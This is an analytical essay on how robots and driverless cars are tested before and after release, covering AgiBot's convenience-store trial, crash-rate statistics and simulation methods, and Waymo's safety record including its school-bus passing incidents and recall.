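The robots in these field studies also had human help. At the concert hall, one person on a balcony controlled SMOOTH's movements and another controlled its speech. The public's reactions were real, but the trial did not show how the robot's own software would have steered through the crowd. In Germany, where the operator stood in plain view, one participant asked how he was supposed to trust the robot if the operator did not.

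### Twenty-four hours in a Shanghai shop

On 2 November 2026 the Chinese company AgiBot began a far more public trial, in which six of its Genie G2 humanoid robots worked in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours from 10 a.m. The store was open to customers, and the livestream drew more than two million viewers, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026). Ren Guanghui, a vice president at AgiBot's research centre, told Gasgoo that a shop is harder than a factory because tasks interfere with each other in a small space. For instance, a robot restocking a shelf may block the place where another has to collect an order.

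AgiBot treated the day as a probation period and announced which robots had passed.

| Task | Completed | Share | Robot in charge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting and serving customers | 683 | 39.5% | Ahao | Passed |
| Fetching and delivering goods | 369 | 21.3% | Huobao | Passed |
| Patrolling and restocking shelves | 277 | 16.0% | Juanwang | Did not pass |
| Making coffee | 147 | 8.5% | Kasha | Passed |
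| Clearing tables | 128 | 7.4% | Lengjie | Did not pass |
| Serving hot food | 126 | 7.3% | Dingjiang | Passed |
| **Total** | **1,730** | | | |

*机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长* (孙 and 游, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, makes clear that these are the company's own statistics. The total averages one task per robot every five minutes. Nearly 40% of the tasks were greetings or other customer service, which may not require the robot to pick anything up. In the Union College trial, a greeting was only the start of the task.

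The figures also count only completed tasks, not attempts, so they do not give a success rate. They do not show how well the robots did each task either. Dingjiang passed despite occasionally dropping a corn cob. Juanwang logged more than twice as many tasks, but AgiBot failed it for showing too little initiative and falling behind the pace of the shop.

During the night shift, Lengjie found the rubbish bin full, left its planned route and went out of the shop, according to the company's account, relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *6 台智元机器人直播在便利店 24 小时打工，4 台成功“转正”*. A human cleaner would have emptied the bin or left the bag beside it. AgiBot could have tested table-clearing a thousand times with an empty bin without seeing this problem. Lengjie also threw away a customer's food after mistaking it for rubbish, as the Chinese AI outlet 新智元 reports in *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸*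 (2026). If AgiBot counts a table as cleared once it is empty, it would have logged that mistake as a completed task.

### How much help the robots had

In *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, the Polish journalist Łysoń (2026) asked how much of the robots' work was really independent. The question is fair because some impressive demonstrations rely on remote control. According to Understanding AI (2026), it is pretty clear that human operators controlled the Tesla robots that served drinks at a 2024 event.

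In AgiBot's trial, by contrast, the robots were supposed to work without human demonstrations or manual debugging on site, according to *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026), a Securities Times report carried by the financial site 东方财富网. They were meant to find the cause of a failure and adjust by themselves. For example, when one robot dropped a sponge cake because it had gripped with the wrong force, it adjusted its gripper and tried again. No human shop manager was beside them between 10 p.m. and 6:55 a.m.

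A remote operator may still have taken over when a robot got stuck. Ren listed the frequency of human takeovers among the things AgiBot measured, which suggests that takeovers were at least possible. The company did not disclose how often operators intervened, or how often the robots needed charging or maintenance, according to the Russian report *Гуманоидные роботы AgiBot G2 целый день работали в круглосуточном магазине*. Without the number of takeovers, we cannot tell from the 1,730 tasks how many fewer staff a shop would need. 新智元 also describes technical experts on site acting as "mentors". One technician said that the team had given Huobao a timed patrol function after noticing that it was slacking.

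### A shop that was partly a stage

The shop had real customers and real orders, so the trial was closer to open use than a laboratory test is. But AgiBot set the date, the jobs and the length of the trial, and it judged the results. The broadcast probably also changed who came, since many people visited to take photographs with the robots. Some of the difficult customers were influencers who were acting. One visitor moved the chewing gum to the wrong place on a shelf, and Juanwang put it back. Others rearranged goods or blocked an aisle to see whether a robot would go round them. These are useful tests of how the robots recover, but people who misbehave for a broadcast have reasons to keep it going, unlike bored children.

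In June, AGIBOT (2026) had reported a 99.99% success rate in an easier setting, a tablet factory where its robots completed 64,828 tasks during a six-day livestream. The factory robots together did about 1,000 tasks an hour, compared with 72 an hour in the shop. They worked in one quality-inspection section, where the objects and the order of work hardly vary, so their success rate does not predict how well a robot will handle sponge cakes, crisps and a full bin.

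A shop can reduce the difference by becoming more like a factory. A FamilyMart in Beijing that uses a robot from Galbot, another Chinese company, was modified and carries fewer kinds of product than a standard branch, according to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Firms Push Robots Into Manufacturing and Convenience Stores*. In a medicine warehouse that Understanding AI visited in May 2026, Galbot had to retrain its robot for every new item. A convenience store that changes its stock each season would have to repeat that work or keep new products away from the robot.

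Seasons can also affect how well a robot handles products already on the shelf. 东方财富网 describes an earlier project in which a well-known chain wanted robots to sell goods at night. In summer, condensation formed on cold glass bottles, and the robot kept dropping and breaking them. The robot also could not reliably pick up items in complicated packaging, and the project failed. A 24-hour trial in November would not have tested the robot on bottles wet with summer condensation, however many customers came in.

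Ren named rare anomalies and adapting to other shops as the remaining technical hurdles. A shop owner deciding whether to hire these robots would want results from several ordinary weeks in more than one shop, including counts of failed attempts and takeovers. AgiBot already has those counts for its one day in Shanghai. Ren said the company tracked the success rate, the first-attempt success rate, the frequency of takeovers and the time the robots took to recover from a fault.

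## Driverless cars: crash rates estimated before release and counted afterwards

AgiBot's shop trial lasted only one day, and outsiders have no failure rate from it, but driverless taxis have a much longer record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle). US companies that run such cars must report their crashes to the federal government, so researchers can calculate Waymo's crashes per mile. Before release, developers had no such record and had to estimate the danger in some other way.

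### How far a test car would have to drive

The obvious way to test driverless cars is to drive them in traffic and count the deaths. In *Driving to safety*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles that would take. At the time, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States.

The rule of three gives the answer if each mile counts as one trial. A run of *n* miles without a death rules out death rates above about 3/*n*, so showing with 95% confidence that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers takes

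*n* ≈ 3/(1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock point out that a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Even if no one had died in those miles, they would have ruled out only rates above 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

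A test that allows no deaths would also fail many fleets that are safer than human drivers. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause three deaths on average. A fleet half as deadly would cause 1.5 on average and have only a 22% chance of causing none and passing. If the fleet causes one death, the same proof requires about 435 million miles, and if it causes two, about 578 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a criterion for judging records with up to ten fatal crashes.

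Proving that the cars are safer than people takes even more driving. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take five billion miles, and a short calculation confirms this. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths and the safer fleet about 43.6. Chance variation in the fleet's count has a standard deviation of √43.6, or 6.6 deaths. The gap of 10.9 deaths is therefore 1.65 standard deviations, just enough for 95% confidence. According to *Automated Driving System Safety*, the bell curve behind such estimates is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The approximation is fair at 44 deaths but poor at two or three.

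Some safety engineers consider the question unrealistic, because nobody releases a car knowing only how far it has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for such engineers, argues that road miles add to the confidence already gained from earlier precautions. Suppose a car is either ten times safer than a human driver or ten times more dangerous. Someone who starts 50% sure that it is safer should be 75% sure after ten million miles without a death, and someone who starts at 90% should reach 96%. The result still depends heavily on the starting figure, which has to come from evidence other than driving.

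### A driving exam in a simulator

Researchers at the University of Michigan have developed a simulated test that could provide some of that evidence. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* (by the same team, 2026) reports the results. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track.

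Their competency test resembles a driving exam and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. The distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds define each cut-in. The team took realistic values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins, then graded the possible cases by how hard the tested car would have to brake, compared with how hard human drivers brake. They left out cases that required almost no reaction or were beyond anything human drivers had managed, and they drew more tests from the harder cases that remained. The program drove each case three times, and one collision was enough to fail the skill.

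Liu and colleagues say that a pass certifies a skill with 95% confidence. They generalize from a few dozen cases to every possible one by assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they define "similar" more narrowly for harder cases. Their results give some reason to doubt this assumption. At one small roundabout, the program got stuck only when another car entered at a particular position relative to its own. A test case with the other car a little further away would have missed the fault.

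Autoware.Universe passed six of the 14 skills, including stopping at traffic lights, following another car and yielding to people at a crosswalk. It failed the other eight by very different margins. It crashed in seven of 273 runs when turning left across oncoming traffic, and in 78 of 99 runs when someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk.

### Making simulated traffic more dangerous

The competency test cannot be used to estimate a crash rate, because it deliberately overrepresents difficult cases. Liu and colleagues estimate the rate with a "driving intelligence test", in which the car drives laps through simulated traffic. The simulated drivers follow patterns from recorded human driving and occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle. The team adjusted how often this happens until the simulated crashes resembled real ones in number and type.

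The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data for 2016 to 2021. The team had tuned the simulator to crash statistics, which makes the match less impressive. The match also shows only that the simulated drivers crash into one another about as often as real drivers do, and real drivers may behave differently around a driverless car.

At three crashes per million miles, nearly every lap would pass without a crash, so the simulator makes dangerous situations more common. At each step, it calculates how likely each nearby vehicle is to cause a crash by multiplying the probability of each manoeuvre by the chance that it would lead to a collision. It then makes the most dangerous vehicle much more likely to carry out its risky manoeuvres, while the others drive normally.

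Counting these crashes at face value would make the car look far too dangerous, so each lap gets a weight:

estimated crashes per lap = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ)/*n*.

Here *c* is 1 if the lap ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight *w* is the probability of that lap's events in ordinary traffic divided by their probability in the test.

In an invented example, one driver in 10,000 runs a red light, and the simulator raises this rate to one in ten. In 10,000 simulated crossings, about 1,000 drivers run the light, and the tested car collides with 300 of them. Each collision is given a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, so together they count as 0.3 crashes. Ordinary traffic would also produce 0.3 crashes on average in 10,000 crossings, because one driver would run the light, with a 30% chance of a collision. But those ordinary crossings would most likely include no collisions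 at all, while the simulator's estimate is based on 300.

The weights correct only for the oversampling. If the simulated drivers ran red lights twice as often as real ones even before the oversampling, the estimate would still include that error. The simulator also uses a model of a human driver to judge which manoeuvres are dangerous. A self-driving car may have difficulty in situations a human would handle, and the simulator won't oversample those situations. The estimate can still be right on average, but it will need many more laps to become precise.

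### One program, two estimates

Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware.Universe had an estimated crash rate of 3.01 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier paper from the same group, *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), reported a rate of 4.16 per 1,000 miles for the same program, about 2,000 times the human rate.

| | *TeraSim* (2025) | Part II (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Laps | about 6,000 | about 3,500 |
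| Program's crashes per million miles | 4,160 | 3,010 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Program's rate divided by human rate | 2,237 | 1,003 |

The program's estimated rate is 1.4 times as high in *TeraSim*, but most of the difference between the multiples comes from the different human rates. If Sun and colleagues had also used a human rate of 3.00, their multiple would have been about 1,400.

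They cite no source for 1.86, but it is close to the 2022 US average of about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles. Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes gives a higher rate, because a crash between two cars counts twice. Waymo puts that national rate at 3.3 per million miles, and it is the right comparison for a count of every crash a single car has. The two papers may therefore have counted human crashes differently, although the 3.00 comes from Michigan alone.

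We can infer little about commercial taxis from either multiple. Autoware.Universe is a research platform, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match Waymo's software. In both studies the testers gave the program the exact position of every object, so no crash could result from a failure to detect something. The conditions in Part II were mild, with daylight, no rain and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour.

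The simulated traffic was more useful for finding faults. Liu and colleagues reported the roundabout fault to the program's developers, who fixed it. Sun and colleagues describe a case where a car cut in, Autoware braked to a complete stop, and the car behind hit it as it slowly pulled away. In the competency test a year later, the program passed the cut-in section in every run, although it overreacted in about four cases out of five. That section had no car following behind, so it could not show the danger of braking too hard.

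The team also ran the program in a real Lincoln on the Mcity track, surrounded by virtual cars. They describe the variety of crashes they saw as consistent with the simulation, but they again bypassed the car's own perception. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving, which used its own cameras, passed all ten of its track cases against a dummy car and a dummy child. Ten passes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. None of these results comes with a crash record from public roads for comparison.

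### What Waymo's cars did in use

Waymo's record covers crashes after release in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and compares them with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
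|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

The counts include injuries to people outside the Waymo car and crashes that another driver caused. The 95% reduction is the least precise of these figures because there were only three serious crashes. If we treat the human figure as exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which would still be large.

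The human figure, or benchmark, is an estimate too. Waymo builds it in five steps:

1. Take police crash records and traffic volumes for the areas where its taxis operate, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
2. Count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, and divide by the miles that people drove.
3. Divide the number of injury crashes by 0.68, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of them never reach the police.
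4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Dense districts usually have more crashes per mile.
5. Multiply the resulting rate by Waymo's own mileage.

Correcting for unreported crashes raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which modestly increases Waymo's reduction from 74% to 82%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. Human drivers may fail to report some of those too, which would make the benchmark slightly too low and understate Waymo's advantage.

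### Who did the research

Waymo's own researchers developed this method and published it in peer-reviewed papers. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. Over 56.7 million miles, they found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using liability claims rather than police reports. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles, which Waymo describes as still under review, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Against recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

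Quartz reports that critics have asked for more evaluations by people without ties to Waymo. The best so far is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and appeared as a preprint in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that, counting crashes a person might have reported to the police, Waymo had 1.28 per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

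These researchers are independent, but some of their data are not, because the crash reports come from the companies and the mileage comes from Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that no other operator publishes enough mileage for such a comparison. The result therefore can't be used to estimate the crash rate of Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, or of Zoox. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage.

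### Which crashes count

Reporting rules were the biggest obstacle for Teoh and colleagues. In the years they studied, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers read the description of every crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 372 reports of driverless Waymo crashes, they counted 64, including 39 they marked only as "maybe".

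If the researchers had counted all 372 crashes, Waymo's crash rate would have been 83% higher than the human one. The conclusion depends on their judgement, but it would hold even if they had made many mistakes. Human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over the same distance, so the researchers would have to have wrongly rejected 139 of Waymo's crashes for its advantage to disappear. Across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers rejected. Adding that share of Waymo's rejected crashes would still leave its rate about 44% below the human one.

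The crash descriptions may be unreliable because the operators write them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS means automated driving system), Jang (2026) had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge a larger set of crash reports by similar rules. In 46% of the crashes for which the federal form named a police agency, the description never mentioned the police and the model labelled the crash as not worth reporting. Some crashes that Teoh and colleagues rejected may also have looked minor because their descriptions left out the police.

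Jang also compared the mix of crash types instead of the rate, which let him include companies that publish no mileage. He used 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of human crashes. Among driverless cars, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For crashes with no other road user involved, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

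A mix of crash types cannot show which group crashes less, because a driver who has ten times as many crashes of every kind as another would have the same mix. But the results are consistent with the mileage-based studies, which found large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The evidence is stronger for single-vehicle crashes, because Jang could check the model's labels against a separate field in the federal data but had no such field for vehicles turning across a path.

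### Differences between cities

The injury figures from Waymo and IIHS agree closely overall, but not city by city.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's data: taxis | Waymo's data: people | Reduction | IIHS: taxis | IIHS: people | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0.39 | 1.73 | 77% |
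| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in San Francisco is more than five times the estimate by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS. The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably arises because Waymo gives extra weight to the streets its taxis use, while the IIHS estimate covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs. Waymo's method seems fairer, because a taxi in a crowded centre should not be judged against drivers in the suburbs. Still, the 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on this weighting.

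San Francisco had the smallest reduction in crashes of all severities among the three cities in the IIHS study, at 35%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but that result comes from two crashes in about 555,000 miles, a distance reported by Collision Repair Mag. The IIHS injury figures for individual cities are also uncertain because they are based on few Waymo crashes: seven in Phoenix, five in San Francisco and two in Los Angeles.

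### Easy roads, empty cars and a low bar

Quartz also reports the objection that Waymo's taxis use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Both comparisons partly allow for this by leaving out freeways. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. This suggests that the taxis spent more of their time on slow streets, where a crash is less likely to hurt anyone. The comparisons can't correct for this because no one has data on human mileage by speed limit. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones, so its taxis were not simply avoiding difficult conditions.

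A driverless taxi can also travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty taxi. Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injuries. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even in an empty car, and that crashes with a deployed airbag have fallen by 82% as well. This answers the objection well because it shows that the taxis have fewer hard collisions, not just fewer passengers.

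Streetsblog USA considers average human driving too low a standard, because the average includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". In simulation, Waymo compares its software with a sober, attentive driver. It can't do the same with real crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. A city deciding whether to replace ordinary traffic would want the comparison with the average, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful friend would want the stricter one.

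The evidence is still weakest on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes up to the end of 2024, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same 50 million miles. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is now close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but the company says this is still too few for a meaningful comparison of deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

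The 271.3 million miles also cover many versions of the software and hardware. Waymo points out that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. The average describes the fleet's history well, but a new version could be worse for months before the average changed much. Injury rates also miss dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt no one, such as mistakes around school buses.

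### Was there a forecast to check?

We could judge whether testing predicted this record if a developer had published an expected crash rate before release, but none appears to have done so. Companies have described their safety procedures in general terms, but Liu and colleagues found the details of their tests largely inaccessible. Waymo checks each new version against its own criteria before release and treats the later crash record as confirmation that the process works. Outsiders can see that the record is good, but not whether it is better or worse than Waymo expected.

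The closest thing to a forecast is a Waymo study of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's researchers reconstructed the crashes in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

These figures do not predict a crash rate, because they cover only situations in which people had already crashed and leave out any new kind of crash that the software might cause. They also concern deaths, which Waymo does not report separately, so the later fall in injury crashes, also 82%, does not confirm them.

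The study implies that the software should be best at avoiding crashes that its own car would otherwise have started. Waymo's later record fits this. It had two injury crashes involving only its own vehicle, 97% fewer than the expected 72, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than expected. In the IIHS study, the other vehicle hit Waymo's car in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. This is a modest success for testing, because almost any cautious driver who keeps to the speed limit would show the same pattern.

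## Driverless taxis in situations their tests had not settled

Waymo's low injury rate is an average over hundreds of millions of miles, so it can stay low even if the cars handle a particular situation badly. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo says none of these incidents involved a collision.

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. The rule protects children drivers can't yet see, such as a child about to step out from behind the bus.

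### An update that made waiting cars move

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo taxi came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus and halted. It then drove round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

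Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, Austin ISD reported that the company's driverless taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

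Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do.
3. With the new predictions, a car that was yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
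4. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The older features had not caused this behaviour, and the new prediction method may not have looked dangerous. Engineers who checked only whether the predictions were accurate could have missed how the car acted on them. The filing does not describe the tests that the August release had passed. Waymo may never have tested a car waiting beside a school bus, or it may have done so in conditions where the car would not have calculated that it was blocking anyone.

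Waymo's on-road monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a taxi slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then carried on. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release, and every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. In December Waymo declared a recall of 3,067 vehicles, but none had to go to a garage because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them.

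### Violations after the fix

Waymo links this fault to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. That leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 violations unexplained. Some of these may not have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause that the update did not address.

The school district told Waymo that five violations had occurred after 5 November, when the company reported that the software updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, since the update took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet, but this delay can't explain violations after that date. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that on 19 December a camera filmed a Waymo car slowing but never fully stopping as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. By mid-January, Austin's total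 had reached 24 violations.

Waymo said that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The district's figures are consistent with that but do not prove it. Austin recorded 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year, then five more in the eight weeks to mid-January. Because of the Thanksgiving and Christmas breaks, that second period had only five or six weeks of school, in which the earlier rate would have produced seven to nine violations. Even if the rate had not changed, the chance of seeing five or fewer would be between one in eight and one in four.

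One of the January violations resulted from a remote worker's error, which no change to the prediction software would have prevented. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue penalties, used video to reconstruct the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a question to a Waymo worker in Novi, Michigan, whose job was to advise the cars remotely: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

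A test of the software alone could have scored this as a success, because the car stopped and requested remote help. To find the fault, Waymo would have had to test the car and the remote worker together, with the camera views and time pressure of an ordinary shift. More than a month before this incident, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped buses. It also asked for every test and simulation related to the problem.

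According to Talk1370, another violation followed on 25 March, and the NTSB added it to its investigation. The preliminary report does not determine the probable cause. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem and what had caused the incidents since. It said that most of the incidents had happened after November 2025. Austin's published totals do not show this, with 19 violations by 20 November and five in the next eight weeks. Either NHTSA knows of many later incidents that those totals do not include, or it is leaving out some of the early ones.

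The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is better evidence of progress than the winter figures. There were roughly 20 weeks of school between April and early November, and at that winter's pace Austin alone would have recorded about 18 violations. However, a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation, as happened in the first case that Waymo's own monitoring found. The improvement also came months after the recall, so it does not show that the November update was enough.

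### Two cars, seven buses and four hours

In early December, Austin's school district let Waymo test its cars with real school buses. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, described the session in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. For four hours, district staff did whatever Waymo's team asked. Hafezizadeh said Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations after the session.

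Waymo called the session a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions", so it may never have meant it as a pass-or-fail test. Recording the lights of seven buses could help a car recognise that a bus is signalling, but it would not necessarily show whether the car then stays stopped, and failing to do so was the fault behind the recall. A parking lot also has no traffic building up behind the car and no children crossing, unless the testers stage them.

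The session was also far too short to measure how often the cars fail. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If "thousands" means 3,000, the cars had about 39,000 encounters in the first three months of the school year. The 25 violations recorded in Austin and Atlanta would then amount to roughly one failure in 1,600 encounters. The true rate would be higher if some violations went unrecorded, and lower if Waymo meant more than 3,000.

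If each of the two cars had met a bus once a minute for the whole four hours, they would have had 480 encounters between them. At a rate of one failure in 1,600 encounters, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been only about one in four. By the rule of three, it would take about 4,800 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an update had brought the rate below one in 1,600.

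An error that occurs once in 1,600 encounters with a stopped school bus is easy to overlook in a small trial or in a single driver. A driver who met one stopped bus every school day would make it about once in nine years. Waymo's fleet made it 25 times in a few months because thousands of cars ran the same software. Sharing software also means that a successful correction can reach the whole fleet in under two weeks.

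### Why Waymo kept driving at school time

In its November letter and a related memo, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those hours. According to the district, Waymo had refused to. By then Waymo knew about the problem that earlier tests had missed, and it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

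As its main argument, the company told Axios that it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Human drivers set a low standard. Austin used to record 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes of school buses a year, and still records a little over 7,000 now that cameras catch offenders. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo taxi, four of them while the taxi was stopped.

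Waymo's 24 violations cannot be compared directly with the 7,000, because there are far fewer Waymo taxis than other cars. Over half a school year, 24 violations would be about 0.7% of the total, so Waymo's cars did better than the average vehicle in Austin only if they made up more than 0.7% of the traffic that met stopped buses. Checking this requires the number of stopped buses each car has encountered, which NHTSA has requested. Waymo reviewed human violation rates before it decided on the recall, but its filing does not include them.

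Waymo also argued that the cars' sensors could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, and that no one had been hit. But sensors cannot detect a child hidden behind the bus, and cars are required to stop in order to protect such children. The 24 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta make 30 passes without a collision. If we treat them as independent trials, they rule out only a collision risk above 9.5% per pass, and a risk just below that would still be far too high. The real risk is surely much lower, partly because many passes happen with no child in the road. The Independent reports that children were visible in seven of 22 recordings.

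Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. That may well be true, and it matters more to most pedestrians than the school-bus record does. But encounters with school buses are a small part of the driving behind the figure, so it is weak evidence about the risk to a child at a bus stop.

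Evidence from other cities gives little indication of how widespread the problem was. Education Week (2026) reported that the Los Angeles school district had no documented violations around its buses, and several other districts did not respond. The Los Angeles count may partly depend on how closely the district looked for violations.

### When every car stops at once

In the school-bus cases, Waymo's cars moved when they should have waited. But *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis froze and blocked other cars because the traffic lights were out.

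Stopping is usually sensible when a single car cannot determine how to proceed. Under the industry's definition of this level of automation, a car should bring itself to a safe stop when something fails. One stationary taxi at a dark junction is a nuisance, but other drivers can normally get round it. If taxis stop in several lanes and at one junction after another, there may be no way round, and cars that could have continued may get stuck behind them, along with fire engines and ambulances.

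Human drivers also hesitate when traffic lights fail, but they do not all hesitate in the same way. Suppose each of ten cars has a one in 1,000 chance of freezing at a junction. If they freeze independently, the chance that all ten freeze together is one in 10³⁰. If they run the same software and a power cut makes all of them freeze, that chance is the chance of a power cut. An engineer cannot work out how likely all ten cars are to freeze together from how often one car freezes on ordinary days.

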